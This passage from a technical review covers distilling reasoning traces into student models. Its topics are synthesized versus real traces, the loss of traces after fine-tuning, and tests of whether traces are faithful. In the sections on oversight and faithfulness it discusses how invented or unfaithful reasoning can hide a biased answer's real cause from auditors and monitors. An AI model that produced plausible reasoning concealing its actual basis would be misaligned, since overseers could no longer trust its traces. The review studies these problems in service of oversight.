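Other studies report that adding synthesized traces improves students. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, with and without traces synthesized by a method they call Trace Inversion. They could also train on R1's real traces, which are public. The "answers" were R1's visible responses, which usually contain a worked solution, so the answer-only students still learned from explanations. JEEBench consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Scores are in percent, and the synthesized traces come from the weaker of two versions of the method.

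| Training data | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Answers, and traces synthesized without summaries | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| Answers, and traces synthesized with summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
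| Answers and R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training Qwen on the synthesized traces mainly avoided the damage that answer-only training did to its MATH-500 score. On JEEBench, it raised Qwen's score eight points above the untrained model's. Llama gained almost nothing from traces synthesized without summaries, and even with the better traces, its score on a programming test fell from 13.1% before training to 8.8%.

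When the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, whose real traces are hidden, Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH-500 after training with a stronger version of the method, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. Llama scored 52.4%, compared with 13.0%. Llama's gain is so large partly because training on answers alone had lowered its score from 42.1%. Training on R1's public traces instead gave 72.2% for Qwen and 59.6% for Llama, so much of the benefit was available without GPT-5.4 mini.

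Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, ran a similar comparison with a much weaker student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and GPT-5.6-Luna as the teacher. The questions, visible responses and training settings were the same with and without the synthesized trace:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 15.0 |
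| Final responses only | 42.8 | 23.4 |
| Synthesized traces and final responses | 51.8 | 29.8 |

They also used four teachers whose real traces were available. Students trained on synthesized traces scored higher than those trained on real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons on maths and science, but did worse on safety. They gave safe replies to harmful requests 9–16% of the time, compared with 16–22% for students trained on real traces. Both rates are very low, and each comes from a single training run.

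*TraceForge* also reports that synthesized traces work better than the teacher's supplied traces, but it includes no student trained only on answers. With the same 5,000 coding questions and the same answers from Claude Fable 5, replacing the supplied traces with synthesized ones raised Qwen3.5-9B-Base's score from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+, two tests of short programs. The HumanEval+ gain is only six problems out of 164. The study trained one student on each dataset, and the HumanEval+ score of the student trained on supplied traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training before returning to 64.6%.

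The supplied traces were probably summaries, because Anthropic doesn't return Fable 5's raw reasoning. If so, the experiment compared full synthetic traces with summaries of the real ones.

The quality of synthesized traces varies widely between methods. When *TraceForge* used Trace Inversion to write traces for another teacher's answers, the student scored 3.7% on HumanEval+, compared with 59.2% with *TraceForge*'s own method.

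### Why both findings can hold

Lee and colleagues compared answer-conditioned traces with traces that the model wrote without seeing the answer. Zhang and Shen compared synthesized traces with no traces. A trace can be worse than one written without seeing the answer and still be better than no trace.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the eight models in Lee and colleagues' study, scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training on answer-conditioned traces, and 89.7% after training on answer-blind ones. A developer who saw only the first two scores would conclude that answer-conditioned traces help, and would miss that answer-blind traces help more. Zhang and colleagues' JEEBench results for Qwen follow a similar order, with 21.6% for answers alone, 36.3% with synthesized traces, and 43.7% with real ones.

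The students also had different amounts to gain. Qwen3-8B already solved 95.2% of MATH-500, so new traces could do little except disrupt its existing approach. Shen and colleagues' student started at 15.0%, so it had far more to learn from any reasonable demonstration.

How the missing reasoning is written matters too, as Lee and colleagues' instruction experiment showed. The models that wrote traces for Zhang, Shen and *TraceForge* had learned from real traces, so they may have imitated a search for the answer instead of arguing backwards from it. This could explain why synthesized traces sometimes beat real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's real traces contain dead ends and that their synthesized versions are cleaner, while *TraceForge* attributes the gain to a writing style familiar to the student. Neither study tested its explanation separately.

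The choice also depends on whether anyone can solve the problem without seeing the answer. Lee and colleagues' main experiment covers only problems that the model could solve unaided, and a developer has little reason to show it the answer to those. For harder problems, the only options may be to use a synthesized trace or leave the problem out. The rescue experiment suggests that leaving such problems out can be better for a student that is already strong, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for a weak student.

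### A plausible account from a different model

Higher accuracy doesn't mean that the synthesized trace matches the teacher's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the two match when the teacher's traces are hidden, but that a match doesn't matter for training a student. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their traces as verbatim records of a model's internal reasoning.

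Whether the added reasoning matches the teacher's own does matter for oversight. Suppose a teacher recommends a laptop because an instruction in its prompt favours that brand. A second model that sees only the question and the recommendation might explain it by the laptop's battery life. The student would then learn the biased recommendation together with an innocent reason, and an auditor reading the training data would find nothing suspicious. None of these studies tested such a case, but it could occur in their data, because the model that writes the reasoning never sees what led the teacher to its answer.

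Readers may also find it hard to recognize invented reasoning. Shen and colleagues told their trace writers never to suggest that they had seen the answer. In *TraceForge*, GPT-6.1-SOL estimated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Its estimates averaged 0.66 for real traces, 0.68 for synthesized traces, and 0.82 for synthesized traces when the method picked the best of four attempts.

Real traces are imperfect too. Anthropic found that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their thinking. But a real trace comes from the same model and attempt as the answer, so it has some chance of revealing a bad reason.

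At test time the student has no answer to consult, so it may really use the steps it writes, even if it learned to write them from invented examples. But Lee and colleagues found that the early-answer habit carried over. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces stated its answer in the first fifth of its trace 45.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the answer-blind student. Part of this gap arose because the answer-conditioned student wrote longer traces. The gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 percentage points when the researchers used a fixed number of characters instead of a fifth of the trace. They didn't alter the later steps to see whether the answer would change, so we can't tell from the experiment how often those steps merely justified an answer the student had already chosen.

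## How reasoning models stop writing traces

A reasoning model can stop writing traces altogether after fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary questions and answers. Twist and colleagues call this reasoning-trace collapse. An overseer then has no trace to read, not even one that states its answer too early. The collapse is easy to miss because the model's accuracy on the new task often rises at the same time.

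### An empty trace is still a target

If a developer replaces a missing trace with an empty pair of tags and doesn't mask them, the model learns to close the block immediately. If the model initially gives the early closing tag a probability of 0.1%, the tag has a training loss of 6.9, ten times that of an answer token with a probability of 50%. The model can learn the early closing tag quickly because it is the same in every record, while the questions and answers vary.

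Leaving the tags out doesn't avoid the problem, because the model is then trained to write the first word of the visible response where it would otherwise have opened its trace.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3's developers had already fine-tuned their largest models on a mixture of responses with traces and responses with an empty block, so that other developers could turn reasoning off by inserting an empty block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones through distillation. In the original training data, the empty block came with a "no think" flag in the user's message or the system message. A company's own records normally have no such flag, so fine-tuning on them can teach the model to turn its reasoning off by default.

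### Four models and 2,674 chemistry questions

Twist and colleagues sort responses by whether the reasoning trace is valid, empty, missing, or truncated. A valid trace is complete, contains text, and can be separated from the answer. An empty trace has tags with nothing between them, a missing trace can't be found, and a truncated trace begins but never properly ends. They also calculate accuracy over only the responses with valid traces.

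They trained four open models for three passes over 2,674 chemistry records, each with an explanation before the answer but no trace. They then tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of programming problems. This table shows the percentage of responses with a valid trace, averaged over two training runs. When reasoning is missing, Qwen3-8B's default format includes an empty pair of tags, while the other three models' formats omit the tags.

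| Model | Chemistry, before | Chemistry, empty tags | Chemistry, no tags | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, empty tags | GSM8K, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.4 | 60.2 | 96.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57.4 | 70.9 | 0.2 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 58.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.6 | 61.5 | 59.2 | 99.6 | 79.7 | 44.9 |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces for chemistry in both formats, while their chemistry accuracy rose from 28.9% and 34.0% to between 51% and 54%. With its default format, Qwen3-8B's share of valid traces fell to about 10% after 1,600 training examples and to zero after 2,800, just over one pass through the data.

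Accuracy rose partly because models that skip the trace can't be cut off partway through it. Before training, 27% of both models' chemistry traces were truncated, and responses without an answer score zero. Among responses with valid traces, accuracy was already 39.6% for Qwen3-8B and 46.5% for Nemotron-7B. A developer who watches only chemistry accuracy would count this training as a success.

The format that preserves the most traces depends on the model. Qwen3-8B kept far more of its GSM8K traces when the tags were omitted, while Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B kept more with empty tags. All three kept fewer with their own default format. Nemotron-7B lost every chemistry trace but kept nearly all its maths traces, so an auditor who tested it only on school maths would conclude that it still reasons before answering. Programming was less sensitive, with at least 68% valid traces for every model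 and format.

### Why accuracy fell on school maths

With its default format, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.3% to 79.5%, but it was still 98.4% when the model wrote a valid trace. The breakdown suggests that most of the loss came from traces the model started but didn't finish, rather than from empty ones. Of its responses, 18.2% had a truncated trace and 21.7% had an empty one. If the truncated responses all counted as wrong, the responses with empty traces must have been right about 93% of the time.

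For Olmo-3-7B, truncation accounts for nearly all of the loss. Trained without tags, it got 41.4% of GSM8K questions right, and almost all of those correct answers followed a valid trace. Nearly all its truncated traces ended well before the 32,768-token limit, so allowing more tokens wouldn't help. Llama-R1-8B's loss looks more like the effect of not reasoning. It answered 76% of questions correctly when it wrote a valid trace and an estimated 61% when the trace was missing.

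Accuracy on questions with a valid trace also depends on which questions still get one, so a model might score well by reasoning only about the easy ones. For Qwen3-8B, the set of questions answered correctly with a valid trace was at least stable in one run. Of the 152 questions in the set at the end of training, about 147 had also been in it 400 updates earlier.

### Other data and larger models

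The collapse also occurs outside chemistry. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths word problems with empty tags, valid traces disappeared on GSM8K and collapsed on chemistry. Training on code affected traces on code most. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but slowed learning of the new task. Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tried, quickly lost its chemistry traces too, though they trained it only once per method.

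*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect in Olmo-3-7B-Think after fine-tuning on medical questions without traces. The model's average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. The average doesn't show whether the model shortened every trace or dropped some and kept the rest. In *GRADE* (2026), a study of models that evaluate AI tutors, a fine-tuned model scored 0.72 on one measure with its reasoning mode off and 0.22 with it on. Inspection showed that the model left traces empty and then wrote free-form maths solutions instead of the required labels.

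Commercial models are also vulnerable. AWS's *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova* reports experiments on Nova 2 Lite, a reasoning model that customers can fine-tune. After training on any of three datasets without traces, the model scored between 0% and 10% on a maths test with reasoning mode on, down from 70% before training. The original model scored 12.9% with reasoning mode off, so a switch to answering directly would not by itself explain the whole drop.

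A reasoning model may stop writing traces even when a minority of its training records include them. In another experiment, AWS varied how many of 10,000 training records had traces. When a quarter or fewer had them, the median response contained no reasoning tokens, compared with 1,254 for the original model. Boizard and colleagues' student models had gained accuracy from similar mixtures, but those students started as base models and had no established reasoning mode to lose.

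### Masking the empty block

The simplest remedy is to mask the empty block, so that the model is not directly trained to write an empty trace. *Qwen3 Best Practices*, a guide for users of the popular training toolkit ms-swift, recommends this method. Twist and colleagues tested it, along with a "response-only" version that also masks the question.

Their third remedy was to add answer-conditioned traces. GPT-5-mini saw the full target response and summarized the steps leading to it. It produced usable traces for 90% of the records, and the rest stayed without traces. Each cell below gives the percentage of valid traces, then accuracy. "Ordinary" means ordinary fine-tuning in the model's default format.

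| Model and test | Ordinary | Empty block masked | Response-only | Teacher-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.0 / 54.1 | 81.4 / 42.8 | 83.0 / 45.1 | 99.2 / 50.8 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 0.0 / 53.5 | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.0 / 50.0 | 97.9 / 44.7 |
| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 0.2 / 54.5 | 61.7 / 41.8 | 53.7 / 38.9 | 98.2 / 55.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 59.2 / 19.9 | 61.9 / 20.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 | 23.6 / 10.9 |
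| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60.2 / 79.5 | 99.8 / 96.5 | 99.6 / 96.5 | 99.6 / 96.7 |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 99.4 / 92.4 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 100.0 / 92.6 | 100.0 / 92.8 |
| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 58.6 / 69.9 | 100.0 / 71.7 | 99.0 / 77.5 | 100.0 / 68.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 44.9 / 41.4 | 69.3 / 64.8 | 52.5 / 49.8 | 21.9 / 21.1 |

Masking restored nearly all the GSM8K traces that Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B had lost, and more than half of the chemistry responses had valid traces. But the masked version of every model except Olmo-3-7B was 3 to 16 points less accurate on chemistry than the version that had lost its traces. A developer who chose by chemistry accuracy alone would usually pick a model that no longer writes traces. The margin of error on each score is about seven points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

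Incomplete or missing traces can explain much of this loss of accuracy. When the masked Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace, it got 52.5% of chemistry questions right, and the response-only version got 54.1%, about the same as the model without traces. For Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, accuracy with a valid trace was higher than that of the collapsed model, though the questions with valid traces may have been easier.

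Teacher-written traces preserved valid traces best in three models and worst in the fourth, Olmo-3-7B. Olmo left 78% of its GSM8K traces unfinished, even though the added traces ended with a closing tag. Twist and colleagues found that none of the unfinished traces in the run they examined had reached the token limit. They suggest that Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning may interact badly with this kind of fine-tuning, but they didn't test that.

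Students can fail to close a trace for other reasons, even when the training data contain complete traces. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, trained students to match only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position. In early runs, Qwen3 students often failed to write the closing tag until the researchers always included both the opening and closing tags in the loss. A Nemotron student failed to write the closing tag when the loss covered 26 or fewer tokens per position. Leaving the closing tag out of the loss can't explain Olmo's problem, because ordinary fine-tuning includes it.

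### Traces from the model itself

The model being fine-tuned can also write the missing traces. AWS tried showing Nova 2 Lite only the question, and also tried showing it both the question and the answer, then filtering out mentions of the answer. It compared both methods with merging, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original models. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then on the maths test, with reasoning mode on.

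| Training task | Before | No traces | No traces, then merged | Own traces, answer hidden | Own traces, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 55.4 / 70.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 60.5 / 8.3 | 66.6 / 67.9 | 65.7 / 59.6 |
| Data from congressional hearings | 45.0 / 70.0 | 61.3 / 6.3 | 59.3 / 70.0 | 55.4 / 73.8 | 61.3 / 65.8 |
| Data from invoices | 81.4 / 70.0 | 88.1 / 9.6 | 82.3 / 70.8 | 86.1 / 67.1 | 87.9 / 67.9 |

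Self-written traces preserved most of the maths score on every dataset, while merging failed on the medical one. Hiding the answer lowered the new-task score on the congressional hearings by about six points, possibly because a model that can't see the answer sometimes argues for a different one, and the record then pairs that argument with the correct answer. Showing the answer avoids this mismatch, but it lowered the maths score on two datasets. The drop was largest on the medical dataset, where it resembles the harm that Lee and colleagues found from traces written with the answer visible.

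Shenfeld and colleagues instead used on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model, given the target response, served as the teacher. Olmo-3-7B-Think then reached 43.7% on the medical questions, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens, close to their original length. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Twist and colleagues didn't try this method on their Olmo model, so it isn't clear whether it would prevent the truncation they saw.

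The ms-swift guide suggests an alternative for Qwen3 that takes less work, which is to add the "no think" flag to every training question. The model should then associate the empty trace with the flag and keep reasoning when the flag is absent. The guide gives no measurements of how well this works. The AWS results suggest it may not work well, because the models AWS trained without traces did badly at maths when reasoning mode was turned back on, even though AWS lists them as trained with it off.

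### A lost habit or a lost ability

AWS says that models whose median response has no reasoning tokens have completely lost the ability to reason step by step. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) suggests that the ability can survive. Sheikh trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct maths solutions, then gave them 20 updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate. Afterwards, none of the versions Sheikh checked opened a trace unprompted, and each solved at most about a third of the maths problems. When Sheikh supplied the trace's opening tag, a version that had seen each maths solution only once solved 94.7%, as many as before the instruction training.

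A model that had seen the same 579 solutions about eight times each needed more than the tag. Its accuracy with the tag fell from 95.4% to 59.3%, often because it stopped after a few lines or looped. Five updates on 160 new worked solutions closed nearly the whole gap with the first model. Twenty updates on chat responses with traces but almost no maths worked just as well, so the model mainly lacked the habit of reasoning to the end.

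Instruction training can harm large models too. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base lost half its accuracy after the same training, even when Sheikh supplied the opening tag of the trace. Sheikh's results for this model measure only how well it reasons once it has started, so they don't show how often a model of this size stops writing traces on its own.

Ghita and Desai ran an answer-only experiment that tested students with reasoning mode off and on. They distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B using 808,712 records of chat, code, maths and science. They deleted the traces and, where a response had bracketed answers, kept only the first, which probably removed the explanation from those records but not from others. After this training, switching reasoning mode on or off still affected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The gap between the two modes was much larger than the differences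 between versions of the loss, which were at most half a percentage point.

That is weaker evidence than a count of valid traces, which Ghita and Desai don't report for this experiment. They also warn against treating the experiment as a controlled test of removing traces, because their full-trace students trained on different data, all of it chat.

A count of valid traces measures only their form. After training on teacher-written traces, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K question, but its accuracy was 68.4%, down from 85.9% before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B's surviving traces declined less in quality. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 valid GSM8K traces correct before training on chemistry and 92 of 100 afterwards. These judgments don't show whether the traces were faithful.

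## Whether the traces students write are faithful and readable

Few studies come close to directly testing whether removing traces from the training data makes a student's own traces less trustworthy. A direct test would train one student on traces and answers and another on the same answers alone, then ask both to reason and check whether the traces they write are faithful and readable. Such studies are rare partly because answer-only students may stop writing traces at all. Most of the evidence concerns training on full traces, so it can help show whether that training produces trustworthy traces, but not whether removing them from the data changes the result.

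A trace can be readable and correct but still unfaithful. In the pen problem, the step "Four lots at £2 is £8" is unfaithful if the model recalled the answer from a similar problem and did not use the multiplication.

### How researchers test faithfulness

The simplest test is to cut the trace short and have the model answer immediately. Suppose the pen trace stops after "Twelve pens is four lots of three" and the model still answers £8. By this test, the missing steps were unnecessary, but the model may have done the same multiplication internally. Cutting the final check wouldn't change the answer either, even if the model had really checked its work. Truncation can therefore make a faithful trace look unfaithful, especially on easy questions.

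Editing a step in the trace shows more directly whether the answer depends on that step. But if the edit introduces an error and the model notices and corrects it, the model will look as if it ignored its trace. A model can also follow every written step and still leave out why it chose those steps.

Testers can plant hints to check whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer. They add a line such as "a professor guessed £9", pick out the cases where it changed the answer, and see whether the trace mentions that influence. This test covers only the planted hint, so it doesn't show whether traces leave out other influences.

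Counterfactual inputs don't require a hint. A second model reads the trace for one question and predicts the first model's answer to a similar question. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, score the improvement as

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{trace}}-a_{\text{no trace}}}{1-a_{\text{no trace}}}$$

where *a* is the share of correct predictions with or without the trace. If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of possible error, for a score of 30%. A low score may mean that the trace is misleading, that the predictor is poor, or that the model answers the same question differently each time.

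These tests can disagree. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three requirements. The trace should be enough to identify the answer (sufficiency), it should include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer (completeness), and changing it should change the answer (necessity). Truncation and editing test necessity, and planted hints test completeness.

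Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B hints on difficult science questions. When a hint changed the answer, 89.4% of Qwen's traces and 54.3% of the DeepSeek model's mentioned its influence. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its trace, Qwen's answer probabilities shifted less than the DeepSeek model's, so by this measure Qwen was less faithful. Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure. It's also possible that Qwen disclosed the hint's influence in its trace but copied the answer from the prompt, so it didn't need the trace to answer.

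The 35-point difference says little about whether distillation harms faithfulness, because both models learned from larger reasoning models.

### Training on answers and then asking for reasons

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tested the reasoning of models trained on answers alone in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one dataset at a time. The training data contained no reasoning steps for MedQA and MedMCQA, which are medical exam datasets, or for CosmosQA, a set of common-sense questions. The GSM8K training data included reasoning steps because training on its answers alone had failed to improve accuracy.

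The researchers then asked each model to reason step by step. They cut off its reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, replaced the later steps with filler, or paraphrased them. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama more often kept its answer when later steps were missing or replaced by filler, which suggests that it relied on those steps less. The two GPT models barely changed.

This is evidence that answer-only training can make a small model's reasoning less faithful, but it isn't evidence that including traces would have prevented the change, because no dataset was used both with and without steps. The difference between Llama trained on GSM8K and Llama trained on MedQA could come from the subject or the answer format.

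The decline may also partly reflect worse reasoning. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama was asked about a man with a painful eye. It said of one symptom after another that "this is a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately" and never compared the possible diagnoses. Such a trace is easy to read, but removing its later steps won't change the answer, because they contain nothing relevant to it.

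GPT-4's stability is also hard to interpret, because even before fine-tuning it usually gave the same answer wherever Lobo and colleagues cut off its reasoning. If it could already answer these questions without the later steps, it relied on them very little, and fine-tuning could not reduce that reliance much further.

Singh and colleagues' table-reranking experiment is a closer comparison because both kinds of student trained on the same task. The answer-only student's traces were more closely associated with its choices, which goes against the assumption that training on traces makes a student's traces more informative.

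Training on especially faithful traces doesn't reliably help either. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on examples selected in several ways, including by faithfulness. Some selections made GPT-3.5's reasoning more faithful, but Llama's became less faithful than under a baseline method. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training increased faithfulness, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

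### Correct traces, wrong traces and what readers prefer

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built traces that a program could check for correctness. For a question about where else a man worked while employed at a certain university, the correct trace classifies the question as one about overlapping periods and then quotes the fact that answers it. The incorrect trace gives the wrong classification and the wrong fact, but both traces lead to the correct answer.

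The study includes answer-only students. The table shows the accuracy of each student's final answers in percent:

| Dataset and student | Answer only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
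| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces clearly beat answer-only training in only one of seven comparisons. The questions mostly require finding a fact in a passage, so this result doesn't contradict the large benefits of traces in maths. The answer-only students wrote no traces, so the experiment can compare them with the other students on accuracy but not on faithfulness.

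Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. This appears to be a share of all problems, including those where the student wrote an incorrect trace. On bAbI, for example, students trained on correct traces got both the trace and the answer right on 22.6% of problems, and only the answer right on 71.5%. They chose the right supporting facts on 24.7% of problems, so most of their traces were incorrect, but when the trace was correct, the answer was too at least nine times out of ten.

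For students trained on incorrect traces, a statistical test found no significant link between whether the trace was correct and whether the answer was. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the two are independent, but a non-significant result doesn't establish independence.

The study also had 100 people rate reasoning about CoTemp questions. Each person saw only one of four types: DeepSeek-R1's traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, or correct traces written by a program. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a high score is bad in the last row.

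| What people rated | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helped me understand why the model acted as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

R1's traces were the hardest to read, but training on them gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and training on the program's traces gave the lowest.

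The study uses its question about gaps to measure "faithfulness", but readers can judge only whether the reasoning seems complete and fits the passage, not whether it matches what the model computed. The program's traces scored highest even though no model had used them to reach an answer. A developer who replaced R1's traces with these cleaner ones would please readers but wouldn't give them better evidence of how R1 reached its answers.

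### Better medical answers with more false steps

Distillation can also teach a student to write convincing reasoning that is less true. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on step-by-step solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for MedQA questions. On 1,273 new questions, its most common answer across 64 attempts per question was correct 74.7% of the time before training and 84.4% afterwards.

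The researchers also split one attempt per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge whether each step contained a factual error. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and a single step, and was told to ignore tone and confidence. Among the steps it was sure about, the error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's rate was 17.3%.

The distilled student also wrote fewer steps. The average number of steps judged correct per response fell from 5.6 to 3.2, while the number judged wrong rose from 2.4 to 3.2.

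Part of the explanation is that choosing among four options takes less knowledge than explaining the choice. In 123 of the 159 questions that the model got right only after training, the correct option had already been its second most common answer, so a small shift in probability was enough to make it the most common. The 9.7-point gain therefore overstates the improvement in a single response. When the model gave only its most likely response, accuracy rose by 3.4 points, from 72.9% to 76.3%.

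Checking the final answer doesn't remove errors in the reasoning steps. On the 784 questions that both versions of the model answered correctly, the step error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who used the distilled student as the next teacher, keeping only responses with correct final answers, would pass on many false medical claims.

Several checks found a change in the same direction. When the judge was not given the correct answer, the rates on 500 questions were 28.8% and 46.2%. A large gap also remained after each model's steps were rewritten in the other's style. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in an estimated 27.4% of the original model's steps and 40.7% of the distilled student's. The size of the gap is less certain. Two smaller judge models did not rate more than half the steps, and if all of those steps were correct,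 the gap would shrink to less than two percentage points.

Larger students showed smaller increases. The error rate rose from 31.5% to 37.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 22.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-32B. Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, improved, with accuracy rising from 48.6% to 67.6% and step errors falling from 56.5% to 49.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, errors didn't increase. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the danger is greatest when a student can imitate an expert's style but lacks the knowledge to get the content right, and when a correct short answer is little evidence that the explanation is correct.

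These findings concern factual accuracy. Jiang and colleagues' one test related to faithfulness pointed to a small improvement. They stopped the reasoning after each step and measured how likely the model was to choose its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, that probability was 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. The distilled model also settled on its answer slightly later, so it may have relied more on its reasoning even though that reasoning was less accurate.

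These comparisons are between the same model before and after training on full traces. They show that including traces in the training data doesn't guarantee that the student will write reliable ones, but they don't show how a student trained only on answers would have reasoned.

### Valid training traces, invalid student traces

The student models in the medical study learned from a fallible teacher, and a fallible judge graded their output. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* avoids both problems by using synthetic school maths, where a program writes perfect traces and checks every step. It trains small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tests them on longer ones.

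At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or formatting mistakes. In those traces, the error was usually a step that used the wrong quantity.

In one problem, a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To count a manatee's organs, a model should use the number of glands. If it uses the number of manatees instead, it gets the same total because both numbers are 21, and someone checking only the sums would miss the error.

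The study also damaged the training traces and included a model trained without any. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Words shuffled in the first 10% of sentences | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Words shuffled in the first 30% of sentences | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
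| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A student that always answered zero would score about 15%. The students trained on lightly shuffled traces learned to begin with gibberish and then write well-formed steps. These students were as accurate as those trained on valid traces, even though none of their traces passed the checker. Unlike in the maze experiments, students trained on traces borrowed from other problems did no better than students trained without traces. Here the student needed at least some of the steps to be about the right problem.

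A trace can also look more purposeful than it is. On problems with 15 operations, models trained on traces that computed only what the question required left out unnecessary quantities 99.9% of the time, which looks like planning. But when the training traces computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of the models' own traces left out the unnecessary ones, so the models had learned much of their concision from the examples.

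The answer-only model's results show that traces were essential for accuracy on the longer problems, but that model wrote no traces to compare with those of the other models. The study doesn't test whether any model's traces were faithful. An invalid trace may still be faithful if it accurately records a mistaken computation that happened to give the right answer.

### Making the trace shorter

Developers who want to spend less on reasoning may shorten traces without removing them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied this using reinforcement learning, which trains models on scores for their own responses, so their models did not learn from a teacher's shortened traces. The study also has no answer-only version. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition maths with three methods: a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than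 other attempts at the same problem.

In 11 of 15 settings, the traces became significantly less useful for predicting answers to similar inputs. Training Olmo with a target length shortened its traces by around 70%, and its score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. But shorter traces aren't necessarily less faithful, since Qwen3-8B's score rose from 29.8% to 33.1% after the relative-length reward shortened its traces by 65%.

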